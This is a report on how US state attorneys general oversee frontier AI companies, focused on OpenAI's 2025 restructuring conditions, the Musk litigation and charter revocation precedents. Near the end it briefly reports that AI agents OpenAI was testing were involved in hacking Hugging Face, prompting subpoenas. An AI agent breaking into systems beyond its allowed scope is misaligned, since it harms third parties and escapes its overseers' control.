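# State enforcement powers over frontier AI companies

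## State officials with power over AI companies, and where that power comes from

Every American state has an attorney general (AG), the state's chief legal officer, who can investigate companies and sue them on the public's behalf. In 2025 and 2026 AGs used those powers against frontier AI companies, the developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Most of the legal tools are much older than the technology. AGs supervise charities, enforce laws against deceptive business conduct, sue over harms to the public, and can ask a court to dissolve a corporation. California's AG also enforces a statute written for frontier AI, and similar laws in Illinois and New York take effect in January 2027, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026).

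The powers an attorney general can use against a company depend on the company's connection to the state. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and headquartered in California, and people in every state use its chatbot, ChatGPT. Each connection supports a different set of powers.

### The office of attorney general

Voters elect the attorney general (AG) in 43 states, according to the National Association of Attorneys General. Governors appoint the AG in Alaska, Hawaii, New Hampshire, New Jersey and Wyoming. Maine's legislature chooses its AG by secret ballot, and Tennessee's Supreme Court appoints that state's AG. An elected AG answers to voters and may belong to a different party from the governor, and both facts influence the office's priorities. *Where AI Regulation Stands Today Part 2* (2026), a client note from the law firm Benesch, argues that this pushes AGs to act on AI early, even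 where legal standards are still forming.

A state attorney general (AG) serves partly as the state government's lawyer. State constitutions or statutes typically require the AG to represent the state in every case in which it has an interest, as Myers explained in *Conduct of Litigation* (2021), and much of that work is bringing or defending cases for state agencies. The AG also acts directly for the public. NAAG's *What Attorneys General Do* includes consumer protection, antitrust and the public's interest in charitable trusts among the typical duties. Lawyers call a state's authority to sue on behalf of its residents *parens patriae*, Latin for "parent of the country".

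Nearly all the cases against AI companies are civil, meaning the state asks for money or a court order. Some attorneys general can also prosecute crimes. In April 2026, Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation into whether an AI company was responsible for its chatbot's part in a violent incident, as Benesch reports.

### How an investigation works

A state attorney general (AG) can demand a company's internal documents before filing a lawsuit, which a private plaintiff usually cannot do. Most consumer protection statutes allow the AG to issue a civil investigative demand (CID), a formal order to produce documents that some states call a subpoena. Many AGs can also require written answers or sworn statements. Open Casebook's *Consumer Protection and State Attorneys General*, a law-school text, describes CIDs as powerful tools that most civil litigants lack. Kelley Drye's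 *State Attorney General Civil Investigative Demands*, written for businesses, warns of serious consequences for a company that complies only in part.

The rulings collected in NAAG's *Recent Decisions on CID Enforcement* suggest that courts give AGs a lot of room at this stage. In 2023 an appeals court refused to quash a New York subpoena to Tyson Foods about meat prices during the pandemic, because Tyson had not shown that the documents were "utterly irrelevant to any proper inquiry" or that the inquiry was obviously futile. In Massachusetts, a subcontractor in a failed purchase of protective gear wrote to the AG declining to comply with a demand, but filed no motion against it. When the AG went to court, the judge held that by not filing one the company had given up its objection to personal jurisdiction, the court's power over it as a defendant. A New Jersey court held that a business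 cannot invoke the privilege against self-incrimination to withhold its corporate records.

These powers have limits. Michigan's consumer protection statute exempts conduct that a regulator has specifically authorised, and in 2023 an appeals court there blocked subpoenas to the drug maker Eli Lilly over insulin prices on that ground. By February 2024 the Michigan Supreme Court had agreed to hear the AG's appeal. Recipients of a demand also gained a clearer route into federal court on April 29, 2026, when the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously for First Choice Women's Resource Centers, a religious nonprofit from which New Jersey's AG had demanded confidential donor information. Sidley's *Supreme Court's First Choice Decision May Expand Federal Court Options* explains that the Court held the demand itself had injured First Choice enough for it to pursue its federal civil rights claim. The Court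 did not decide whether the demand was lawful.

An AG can keep gathering evidence after filing a lawsuit. A Pennsylvania trial court allowed the state's AG to use the pre-trial exchange of documents to look for violations the office had not known about when it sued, within a period that began five years before the complaint.

### Suing alone, in coalitions and with hired lawyers

An AG can bring a case alone, and some of the largest recoveries from technology companies have come that way. In May 2025, for example, Google agreed to pay Texas $1.38 billion. In a multistate action, several AGs investigate, sue or settle together. Each still relies on the law that applies in their own state, but they share the work and the company faces them all at once. The AGs of Connecticut, Maryland, Minnesota and New York, for instance, sent parallel CIDs to WinRed, a political fundraising platform, about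 pre-ticked boxes that signed donors up for repeat donations. WinRed sued in Minnesota, arguing that the federal election statute preempted, or displaced, state law. It lost, according to NAAG's *Minnesota Attorney General CID to Political Action Committee Not Preempted*.

In June 2026, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general opened an investigation of OpenAI (Stan, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*, 2026). New York served the subpoena, which covered advertising, user engagement and retention, consumer and health data, the treatment of minors and seniors, deep-learning models, and internal policies. An investigation of this kind is neither an accusation in court nor a finding of wrongdoing. OpenAI said it was cooperating.

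Coalitions of state attorneys general can sue without the federal government's agreement. In March 2026, eight attorneys general sued to block the merger of the broadcasters Nexstar and Tegna hours after federal authorities cleared it, and won a preliminary injunction that stopped the companies from combining their operations, according to Troutman Pepper Locke. Benesch notes that a multistate settlement can also require a company to change its practices nationwide, even where the states' laws differ.

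Many AGs hire private law firms on contingency, paying them a share of whatever the state recovers. The practice took off with the tobacco lawsuits of the late 1990s, and Bloomberg Government's *States Turn to Outside Firms to Generate Big Privacy Settlements* (2025) describes its spread to technology cases. Edelson, a firm that has helped Minnesota and Utah sue TikTok, typically takes 20%. It received $1.9 million of a $9.5 million settlement between the District of Columbia and Google. Norton Rose Fulbright stood to earn as much as $371 million from the Texas settlement. Nebraska's AG, Mike Hilgers, said contingency fees appeal to a small state because its consumer team has six or seven lawyers on a given day and the fees put no taxpayer money at risk. Marc Zwillinger, a lawyer who has defended technology companies against AGs, objects that an office supposed to weigh the interests of justice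 ends up behaving like an ordinary plaintiff.

Rhode Island's Supreme Court approved such fees for non-criminal cases in 2008, in a suit against makers of lead pigment. The court found "nothing unconstitutional or illegal or inappropriate" in them, in a passage reproduced in Open Casebook's *Retention of Private Counsel by attorneys general*. It required the AG to remain in control of the litigation, according to a paper from the Federalist Society, a conservative legal organisation.

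### Three ties between a state and a company

*Incorporation* ties a company to the state that created it as a legal person by accepting its charter. A company can incorporate in almost any state, even one where it has no office. Only that state can end the corporation's existence, and that state's law governs how the company runs itself.

*Operation* ties a company to any state where it has offices, staff or property. A state's attorney general can usually supervise a charity that operates there, even if another state chartered it. The location of a company's head office also affects personal jurisdiction. Under the US Supreme Court's decision in *Daimler AG v. Bauman* (2014), a corporation is normally "at home" in its state of incorporation and the state where it has its principal place of business. Courts in those states can hear any claim against it, wherever the events happened.

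Customers tie a company to more states than its charter or offices do. A state that neither chartered a company nor hosts its offices can still sue over what the company does to people there. Its courts have personal jurisdiction if the company has deliberately done business in the state and the claim arises from or relates to that business. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Montana* (2021), the Supreme Court let Montana and Minnesota courts hear injury claims against Ford because it sold and advertised the same models in those states, although it had first sold the cars involved elsewhere. If a chatbot has users across the country, every AG could potentially sue. A company can change where it is chartered and where it has offices, and California's AG obtained OpenAI's promise to stay in the state, as the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization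 Plan* (2025) records.

### The powers themselves

The law requires a nonprofit to use certain property, called its charitable assets, for its stated purpose. Charity oversight is the AG's authority to enforce that requirement. A charity has no shareholders to sue directors who stray from its purpose, and its beneficiaries are often too many or too vaguely defined to sue, so the AG acts in their place.

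All fifty states have a consumer protection statute that forbids unfair or deceptive business practices, though the wording varies and some states exempt lenders, utilities or insurers (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, *Algorithmic UDAP*, 2025). Under the federal law that these statutes resemble, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who interprets it reasonably, on a point that matters. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh.

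A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public, such as the right to use a road or to breathe clean air. The state can ask a court to order abatement, which requires the defendant to end the nuisance or pay for ending it.

A state can ask a court to revoke the charter of a corporation it created, ending the corporation's legal existence, if the corporation has seriously abused its corporate powers. The traditional lawsuit for this is *quo warranto* ("by what authority"), in which a state challenges a corporation's right to exist or to exercise a power. In Delaware, the attorney general brings the case in the Court of Chancery, the state's specialist business court.

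Under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the state where a company is incorporated governs relations among its directors, officers and shareholders. A California court hearing a shareholder's complaint about the directors of a Delaware company would therefore apply Delaware law. The doctrine does not cover how the company treats its customers.

| Power | Who holds it | Tie it needs | What a court can order |
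|---|---|---|---|
| Subpoena or CID | Every AG, under that state's statutes | Usually customers or operation | Compliance with the demand; in some states, penalties for refusal |
| Charity oversight | AG of the state that chartered the charity, and usually of a state where it operates | Incorporation or operation | A halt to a transaction, return of misused charitable assets, removal of directors |
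| Consumer protection statute | Every AG | Customers | An injunction (an order to stop or change a practice), civil penalties, repayment to consumers |
| Public nuisance | AGs and, in many states, local governments | Harm within the state, often to customers | An injunction; abatement |
| Charter revocation | AG of the chartering state | Incorporation | Dissolution of the corporation and the winding up of its affairs |

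### The companies' legal forms, and why charity law reaches only OpenAI

Two of the five leading American developers are public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit corporations whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit. One is OpenAI Group PBC. The other is Anthropic, whose *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October to sell shares to the public, identifies it as Anthropic, PBC, a Delaware corporation. Google's parent, Alphabet, and Meta are ordinary business corporations, and both gave Delaware as their state of incorporation in their annual reports for 2024. xAI now belongs to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) dates its acquisition of X.AI Holdings to February 2, 2026, and gives Texas as SpaceX's state of incorporation.

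| Company | Legal form | State of incorporation | Head office | Who controls the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | PBC, under a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation | Delaware, for both | San Francisco, California | The Foundation appoints every director |
| Anthropic | PBC | Delaware | San Francisco, California | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority |
| Google | Subsidiary of Alphabet, an ordinary corporation | Delaware | Mountain View, California | Alphabet's shareholders; its two founders hold most of the votes |
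| Meta | Ordinary corporation | Delaware | Menlo Park, California | Shareholders; Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, an ordinary corporation | Texas | Starbase, Texas | Shareholders; Musk holds most of the votes |

OpenAI is the exception because it began as a charity and a charity still controls it. Its founders set it up in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and the nonprofit added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Frazier argued in *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* (2025) that OpenAI in effect made a contract with Delaware and California to keep to its mission in return for advantages such as tax exemption. Under Delaware law the AG represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware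 Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The AGs of Delaware and California negotiated conditions on the company's 2025 restructuring on that basis.

According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% of OpenAI Group when the restructuring closed, a stake then worth about $130 billion, and can replace the company's directors at any time. Because the Foundation is a charity, an attorney general who supervises it has a say in how it uses its power over the company. The Foundation was still in control in October 2026. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a campaign site critical of the company, acknowledged this but objected that all but two of the Foundation's eleven directors also sat on the company's board.

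Anthropic's arrangement looks similar but doesn't involve a charity. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company, holds a special class of stock that can elect a majority of the board but carries no right to the company's money. The duty to balance profit against public benefit comes from the part of Delaware business law that covers PBCs. That law lets stockholders enforce the duty only if they hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million, if that is less. It gives the AG no special role in enforcement.

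## OpenAI's restructuring and the oversight of charities

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC), after a year of talks with the attorneys general (AGs) of Delaware and California. Its original plan would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. The two AGs had leverage because of their power to supervise charities, and under their pressure OpenAI dropped that plan and accepted a list of conditions without either of them having to sue.

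### What an attorney general would have to prove

California's main statute, the Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act (Government Code section 12580 onward), gives the state attorney general (AG) primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, but the act also covers out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California, and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI relies on that coverage. The AG can investigate under section 12588 and sue under section 12591. Under section 5142 of the Corporations Code, the AG can also ask a court to stop or correct a breach of a charitable trust, or to award damages for it. The AG has to show that the nonprofit held property for a charitable purpose and that its directors diverted the property or were about to.

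Delaware relies more on court decisions. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the state's Supreme Court held that those who control a charitable corporation have a special duty to advance its goals and protect its assets. An action that clearly threatens those goals exceeds the corporation's powers, and a court can block it. An attorney general can win such a case without proving theft or bad faith if the arrangement itself defeats the charity's purpose.

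It was hard to predict how a judge would apply these rules to OpenAI. When American hospitals and health insurers gave up their nonprofit status in the 1990s, regulators mostly asked whether the charity had received a fair price for what it surrendered. OpenAI's stated purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. The company defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A nonprofit with that purpose might value control over an AGI developer more than any sum of money. No court has decided whether OpenAI's nonprofit could lawfully sell that control.

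### How the plan changed

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, wrote to OpenAI in October 2024 after news broke of the planned conversion. The Delaware Department of Justice says its review began on October 9. OpenAI published the plan in late December. A new public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", and the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have owned shares in the company without controlling it. The attorneys general would also have lost most of their power over the company, because their authority over the nonprofit would no longer have extended to the business.

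Two groups petitioned against the plan in April 2025. A coalition of California nonprofits led by the San Francisco Foundation asked California's AG, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. The other group was Not For Private Gain, a campaign whose organisers include Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee. Its *An Open Letter* argued that OpenAI's mission is to make sure AGI benefits everyone, not to build AGI. On that reading, the nonprofit's control over how the company develops AGI is a central part of the charity's purpose, and giving up that control would breach the directors' duty to the public, whatever the nonprofit received in exchange.

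On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would stay in control after all. Jennings's office attributed the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two AGs. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, also acknowledged changing the plan in discussions with the two states. Ten days after the announcement, OpenAI (2025) defended the revised plan in a letter to Bonta's office, accusing its most powerful detractors, including Elon Musk, of spreading a false narrative to advance their commercial interests. Musk owns a competitor, xAI, but most of the petitioning groups were charities and advocacy organisations with no rival product, so the accusation did little to answer their legal argument.

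In a second letter that May, Not For Private Gain pointed out an important gap in the new plan. Until then, OpenAI had run its business through a limited liability company, whose owners can largely decide whom its managers must serve. OpenAI's rules put the mission ahead of investors, and the AGs could enforce them. By default, a PBC's directors only have to balance the mission against shareholders' interests. OpenAI also had not settled whether the nonprofit would be able to dismiss those directors.

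In September 2025 Jennings and Bonta wrote jointly to OpenAI about the safety of ChatGPT. Press reports had linked long conversations with the chatbot to the suicide of a young Californian and to a murder-suicide in Connecticut. The AGs told the company that its safeguards had not worked, and brought child safety into their review of the restructuring. Jennings's office had hired outside lawyers and the financial adviser Moelis & Company to examine the deal. California signed its memorandum with OpenAI on October 27, and Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection the next day, when the restructuring closed.

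Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compared the final structure with the earlier ones:

| | Structure from 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission outrank profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| What does the nonprofit control? | Management of the business | Nothing beyond a minority shareholder's vote | Appointment of directors, and approval of safety and security decisions |
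| Who governs AGI once it exists? | The nonprofit | The plan did not mention it | The company, subject to the nonprofit's powers over directors and safety |
| What share does the nonprofit own? | About 2%, according to a 2023 press report | Roughly 9–19%, judging by press reports | 26% |
| Who receives profits above the cap on investors' returns? | The nonprofit | Shareholders, because OpenAI would remove the cap | Shareholders, though the nonprofit has a warrant for more shares |

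### The conditions

The two states' documents are very similar, and Not For Private Gain counted 20 concessions in them. Only California's includes OpenAI's pledge to keep its headquarters in the state.

The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, holds a special class of stock called Class N. While it does, only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. Other shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Without that limit, they could undo the Foundation's choices by dismissing each new director. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell its major assets or create other shares that vote on directors. The Foundation's control is not permanent, however, because its board can give up the Class N stock.

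On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI wrote this rule into the company's certificate of incorporation, under a section of Delaware law that lets a corporation alter its board's usual powers. The rule partly closes the gap that critics identified in May, but directors can still weigh the mission against profit in other decisions, such as pricing or political lobbying.

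The Safety and Security Committee remains part of the Foundation, not the company. It can order the company to reduce a risk, including by halting a model's release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. A contract between the Foundation and the company gives the committee an "effective approval right" over safety decisions. The committee's chair must be a Foundation director who isn't on the company's board, but may attend all of that board's meetings and receives the same information as its members. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, was the first chair under the new structure. Some of the committee's powers come from a September 2024 resolution that OpenAI had not published when the deal closed, so outsiders couldn't check their exact scope.

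When the restructuring closed, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI agreed that within a year, at least one more director would serve only on the Foundation's board. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on the different duties of each role. A majority of the company's directors must be independent, meaning that they aren't employees and have no relationship that could compromise their judgment. The company's board decides who meets that standard.

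The OpenAI Foundation received a 26% stake in the company and a warrant entitling it to more shares if the share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI didn't disclose how many. Not For Private Gain worried that the warrant rewards the Foundation for favouring speed when caution might serve the public better. California's memorandum sets no minimum for the stake, so the company could shrink it by issuing new shares. The company must give the Foundation reasonable access to its research, models and staff, free of charge. If the two disagree about what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides.

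California's attorney general can meet the company's senior executives every quarter and members of a Foundation committee twice a year. The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, which Delaware law does not normally require of a public benefit corporation.

The Foundation must give California's AG at least 21 days' written notice before agreeing to a change of control of the company, a new company mission, weaker rights for the Class N stock, or a headquarters move out of California. The 21-day period does not start if the notice is incomplete. The AG can hire experts to study the proposal at the Foundation's expense. An ordinary stock market listing would not require notice as long as the Foundation kept control.

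OpenAI also promised that the company would publish the OpenAI Charter, a set of principles from 2018, and follow it in pursuing the mission. In the Charter, OpenAI committed to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and help it instead if that rival came close to building AGI first.

### Which promises a court could enforce

California's memorandum is a signed agreement that neither side can end alone. OpenAI and the AG agreed that the Superior Court in San Francisco would settle any dispute over it. They set no fine for breaking a promise, so a judge would have to use ordinary remedies, such as ordering OpenAI to do what it agreed to do. Jennings's statement, by contrast, is a decision not to object on certain conditions. According to the article *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, both AGs made their non-objection depend on OpenAI meeting the conditions and reserved the right to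 go to court.

The most enforceable promises require OpenAI to do something specific. A judge could easily establish whether the Foundation gave 21 days' notice, whether the company published its annual report, or whether a second director sat only on the Foundation's board. It would be much harder to show that OpenAI had broken its promise to "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens", since almost any measure might count. An AG would also struggle to challenge a director's independence, because the company's board has the authority to judge it.

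Enforcing the safety terms would be more complicated. The rule about ignoring profit binds the company's directors through its certificate of incorporation, and the safety committee's approval right comes from the contract with the Foundation. The Foundation is the natural party to enforce both, but most of its directors sit on the company's board and would in effect have to sue themselves. If the Foundation failed to act, an AG could sue its directors for breaching their duty to the mission. Not For Private Gain argues that the AGs could do this if, for example, the committee allowed a dangerous release for commercial reasons. But judges tend to defer to directors who informed themselves and acted in good faith. An AG would need evidence of the committee's reasons, which is one reason Not For Private Gain called for the AGs to require written records at the time of each major decision.

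OpenAI's promise to help a safety-conscious rival is probably its least enforceable. Not For Private Gain noted that the promise would be legally binding only if OpenAI put it in the company's certificate of incorporation, which it had not done.

The notice requirement gives the AG three weeks to prepare a lawsuit, but no veto. The Foundation could still approve a change of control over the AG's objection unless a court intervened, and the AG would have to win under the same general charity law that applied before the deal.

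Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring on the condition that OpenAI had given his office accurate and complete information, and he waived none of his rights. If OpenAI withheld something important, he could argue that his promise no longer holds. But a judge would probably be reluctant to unwind the restructuring after investors have relied on it, and might order a narrower correction.

### Was it a good deal for the public?

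Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, wanted the AGs to reject the restructuring. In its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, the group opposed a plan to give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake and argued that OpenAI had plainly been operating as a for-profit business since at least November 2023, when the nonprofit's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, then reinstated him within days, after staff threatened to leave. Public Citizen's Robert Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", saying there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business.

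Altman's dismissal in 2023 supports Weissman's view. The nonprofit's board had full legal authority to dismiss him but couldn't uphold the decision against opposition from employees and investors. The final deal gives the Foundation fewer powers than the nonprofit had then, and most of the people who would exercise them are also directors of the company.

Jennings defended the deal as a way to keep OpenAI innovating while strengthening the "guardrails" on its technology. Not For Private Gain called the restructuring contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission, but also "a substantial improvement" on the December 2024 plan. It said the AGs might supervise OpenAI more closely than before, because they now had specific promises to check and regular meetings where they could ask about them.

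If the attorneys general had sued, they might have preserved the old structure, in which the mission came before profit in every decision. They might also have lost after years of litigation, leaving OpenAI free to adopt something closer to its original plan. Given how little precedent there was, settling for partial control was a defensible choice. The settlement's value depends heavily on whether the attorneys general are willing to use the powers they kept.

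### Musk's lawsuit and who else can enforce a charity's purpose

Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's charitable purpose himself. He co-founded the nonprofit in 2015 and gave it about $38 million. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, alleging that he had donated on the understanding that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit and share its technology openly. His main claim was breach of charitable trust.

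In March 2025 the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, declined to block the restructuring while the case went on. It was unclear whether Musk's donations had created a trust. If they had, she said, the balance of fairness "would certainly tip toward plaintiffs" (Fortune, 2025). Geeta Kohli Tewari, a professor at Delaware Law School, told Fortune that without a binding contract, a donor cannot control a nonprofit's decision to convert.

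OpenAI then argued that Musk had no right to sue. Gonzalez Rogers rejected that argument in January 2026 in her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, which traces how California law came to let people other than the AG bring such cases. Until 1964, only the AG could enforce a charitable trust. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons*, the California Supreme Court let some of a college's own trustees sue, partly because an AG cannot realistically police every charity alone. The court still wanted to protect charities from harassing lawsuits by the general public. In 2005, a California appeals court allowed a donor to sue UCLA's fundraising foundation over a gift for a professorship in heart and chest surgery, based on the allegation that the university had not met the donor's conditions.

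Gonzalez Rogers concluded that Musk could sue as a donor. She relied on those cases and on the *Restatement (Third) of Trusts*, an influential summary of American trust law, which lists donors who create a charitable trust among those who can enforce it. OpenAI objected that Musk had given most of the money through donor-advised funds. These are accounts run by a sponsoring charity, which legally owns the money and takes the donor's advice on where to send it. The judge decided that Musk could still sue after using an intermediary, because a large number of charitable gifts would otherwise become much harder to protect.

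The judge also left for trial whether Musk's gifts to OpenAI had created a trust, finding enough evidence on both sides. A gift for a charity's general purposes does not create a trust, but a gift for a specific purpose can. OpenAI contended that Musk had given without conditions, while Musk testified that he had given on the conditions that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and remain open source. The evidence included Brockman's private notes from November 2017, in which he wrote that he did not want to say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they became a for-profit three months later "then it was a lie". OpenAI also acknowledged moving "substantially all" of the nonprofit's intellectual property, and all its employees, to the for-profit arm after creating it in 2019.

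The trial ended on May 18, 2026, without a decision on whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust. After three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, according to Fortune (2026). The limit was three years, so his claims were timely only if he had discovered the alleged wrong in August 2021 or later. The jury's role was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The Decoder (2026) reported that the verdict form covered only the time limit. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told the Daily Journal that there was "no finding on breach of charitable trust". Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

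OpenAI's lawyers also defended the restructuring itself, telling the jury that the Foundation's stake was by then worth roughly $200 billion and that this made the Foundation one of the best-funded nonprofits in the world (Law360, *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*). Because the jury decided the case on the time limit for suing, OpenAI did not win a ruling that the stake was an acceptable exchange for the nonprofit's former control.

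Musk's case suggests that a donor can enforce a charity's purpose alongside the AG, at least in California, but the donor, unlike the AG, has to prove that a particular gift came with particular conditions. Gonzalez Rogers's ruling on donors is a trial judge's decision, so other courts need not follow it and the Ninth Circuit could reject it. People who merely use ChatGPT, or belong to the "humanity" that OpenAI promised to benefit, generally have no claim.

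An AG has a stronger position because the AG can rely on the purpose in the nonprofit's founding documents, without having to show what any donor intended. California's AG also has ten years to bring a charitable trust case under section 12596 of the Government Code. A claim over the 2019 transfer of assets therefore appears to remain open until 2029, long after Musk's deadline passed.

### The first test of the 2025 conditions

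When the restructuring closed, Jennings warned that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". A year later, on November 2, 2026, Baker (2026) reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that her agency, the Delaware Department of Justice, had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. The hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, involved AI agents that OpenAI was testing. California's attorney general also subpoenaed OpenAI, over what CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes as a series of incidents.

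Delaware could plausibly connect the hack to the 2025 conditions. The Foundation's safety committee oversees how the company develops models as well as their release, so the state could ask what the committee knew about the tests and whether it required any precautions. If its members had ignored a serious risk for commercial reasons, Jennings could argue that they had breached their duty to the mission. The subpoena contains no allegation that OpenAI breached the 2025 conditions, though.

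As of early December 2026, there was no clear public sign that either state had formally invoked the 2025 conditions. California could do so by asking the San Francisco court to enforce the memorandum. Delaware could argue that OpenAI had failed to meet the terms on which Jennings agreed not to object, or sue the Foundation's directors under general charity law. Some campaigners have gone further and asked for OpenAI's corporate charter to be revoked.

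## Charter revocation, from Standard Oil to the petitions against OpenAI

Lawyers sometimes call charter revocation the corporate death penalty. H2O's *Corporate Death Penalty* (2024), a chapter from a free law-school textbook, describes it as a rare remedy for organisations that commit severe and continual crimes. In December 2024 Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, cited the power to revoke charters in a letter about OpenAI's nonprofit parent.

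### The law in Delaware, California and New York

Quo warranto began as a way for English kings to make nobles and towns prove their right to a privilege. American states adopted it for corporations, because a charter was also a privilege the state had granted. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Cosmopolitan Club v. Virginia* (1908) that revoking a charter for misuse does not break any contract between the state and the corporation. A company therefore can't rely on the constitutional ban on state laws that impair contracts to fight such a revocation.

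Section 284 of title 8 of the Delaware Code allows the Court of Chancery to revoke a corporation's charter for "abuse, misuse or nonuse of its corporate powers, privileges or franchises". The state can't sue over nonuse in a corporation's first two years. The section doesn't define abuse or misuse, so their meaning depends on past cases.

California's AG can sue under section 1801 of the Corporations Code to dissolve a corporation that has seriously violated the state's corporation statutes or fraudulently abused its powers. If the company could correct the problem itself, the AG must first give it 30 days to start doing so. The court can order a lesser remedy instead of dissolution. New York's Business Corporation Law allows the dissolution of companies that do business in a "persistently fraudulent or illegal manner" or abuse their powers contrary to public policy, and the state has a similar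 law for nonprofits.

In Delaware, where every leading developer except xAI is incorporated, only the AG can bring a section 284 case, so campaigners can petition the AG but can't sue if the AG refuses. Private parties have a little more influence under another section of the Delaware Code, *Failure of corporation to obey writ of mandamus* (2023), which still uses the name quo warranto. A writ of mandamus is a court order to carry out a legal duty. If a corporation ignores one for 30 days, a party to that case can report it to the AG, who must then act.

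### What a court has to find

In 1954 Delaware's attorney general tried to close the National Association for Advancement of White People, a segregationist group that had encouraged a school boycott in Milford after the high school admitted eleven Black students. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Young v. National Ass'n for Advance. of White People* (1954), the judge wrote that courts usually look for "a sustained course of fraud, immorality or violations of statutory law". He found that the group had exceeded its charter and taken part in an effort to break the school attendance law. But he refused to suspend it while the case continued, because the boycott no longer threatened attendance and a suspension would have disabled the group as completely as a final judgment.

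Four years later, in *Craven v. Fifth Ward Republican Club* (1958), the same court, the Delaware Court of Chancery, gave an AG a smaller interim order. The club, a Wilmington nonprofit, was supposed to promote charity and good citizenship, but the AG alleged that it mainly sold alcohol outside legal hours. The state's Liquor Commission had penalised its president four times in seven years. The judge said that serious, continuing crimes by a corporation's agents could well amount to misuse of its charter, but he left that question for later and banned the illegal sales.

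Delaware revoked the charter of the Decimo Club in 1928. The club had more than 60,000 members and a nonprofit charter for social and fraternal purposes. Members had to join a trust and pay it $5 a month, of which $3 went into shares of a for-profit company, Decimo Industries. If the trust ended, the club would own the trust's assets. Although the entities were separate, the court concluded that making money for members was one of the club's main purposes. The court said that a nonprofit could run a business on the side, but that this one had misused its charter.

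Courts elsewhere have disagreed about how bad the conduct must be. H2O contrasts two cases. An Illinois medical school lost its charter in 1899 for selling degrees at $25 each, without any finding of a crime. A trial court revoked a Nashville baseball club's charter for playing on Sundays, but Tennessee's Supreme Court reversed the decision in 1912 because the offence was too minor.

Delaware extended its revocation power to limited liability companies in 2018 and soon used it against Backpage, a website notorious for sex trafficking. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *Backpage.com to Lose Delaware LLC Formations* (2019), four linked companies agreed to give up their certificates of formation, the equivalent of a charter. The cancellation would not take effect until 31 days after the federal criminal case ended, because prosecutors had asked Delaware to wait. Backpage had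 already pleaded guilty, agreed to forfeit its assets and stopped operating, so the agreement is a weak precedent for closing a working company that contests revocation.

### Standard Oil and the trusts

In the 1880s the owners of 39 oil companies transferred their shares to nine trustees, who ran the whole group as the Standard Oil Trust. Ohio's attorney general, David Watson, came across the trust agreement in a book in 1889. He sued in May 1890 to dissolve the Standard Oil Company of Ohio, according to The Observatory's *The Breaking Up of the Trust*, which reprints a chapter of the journalist Ida Tarbell's 1904 history of Standard Oil. Mark Hanna, a powerful Ohio Republican, pressed him to drop the case. A later attorney general, Frank Monnett, alleged six attempts to bribe Watson.

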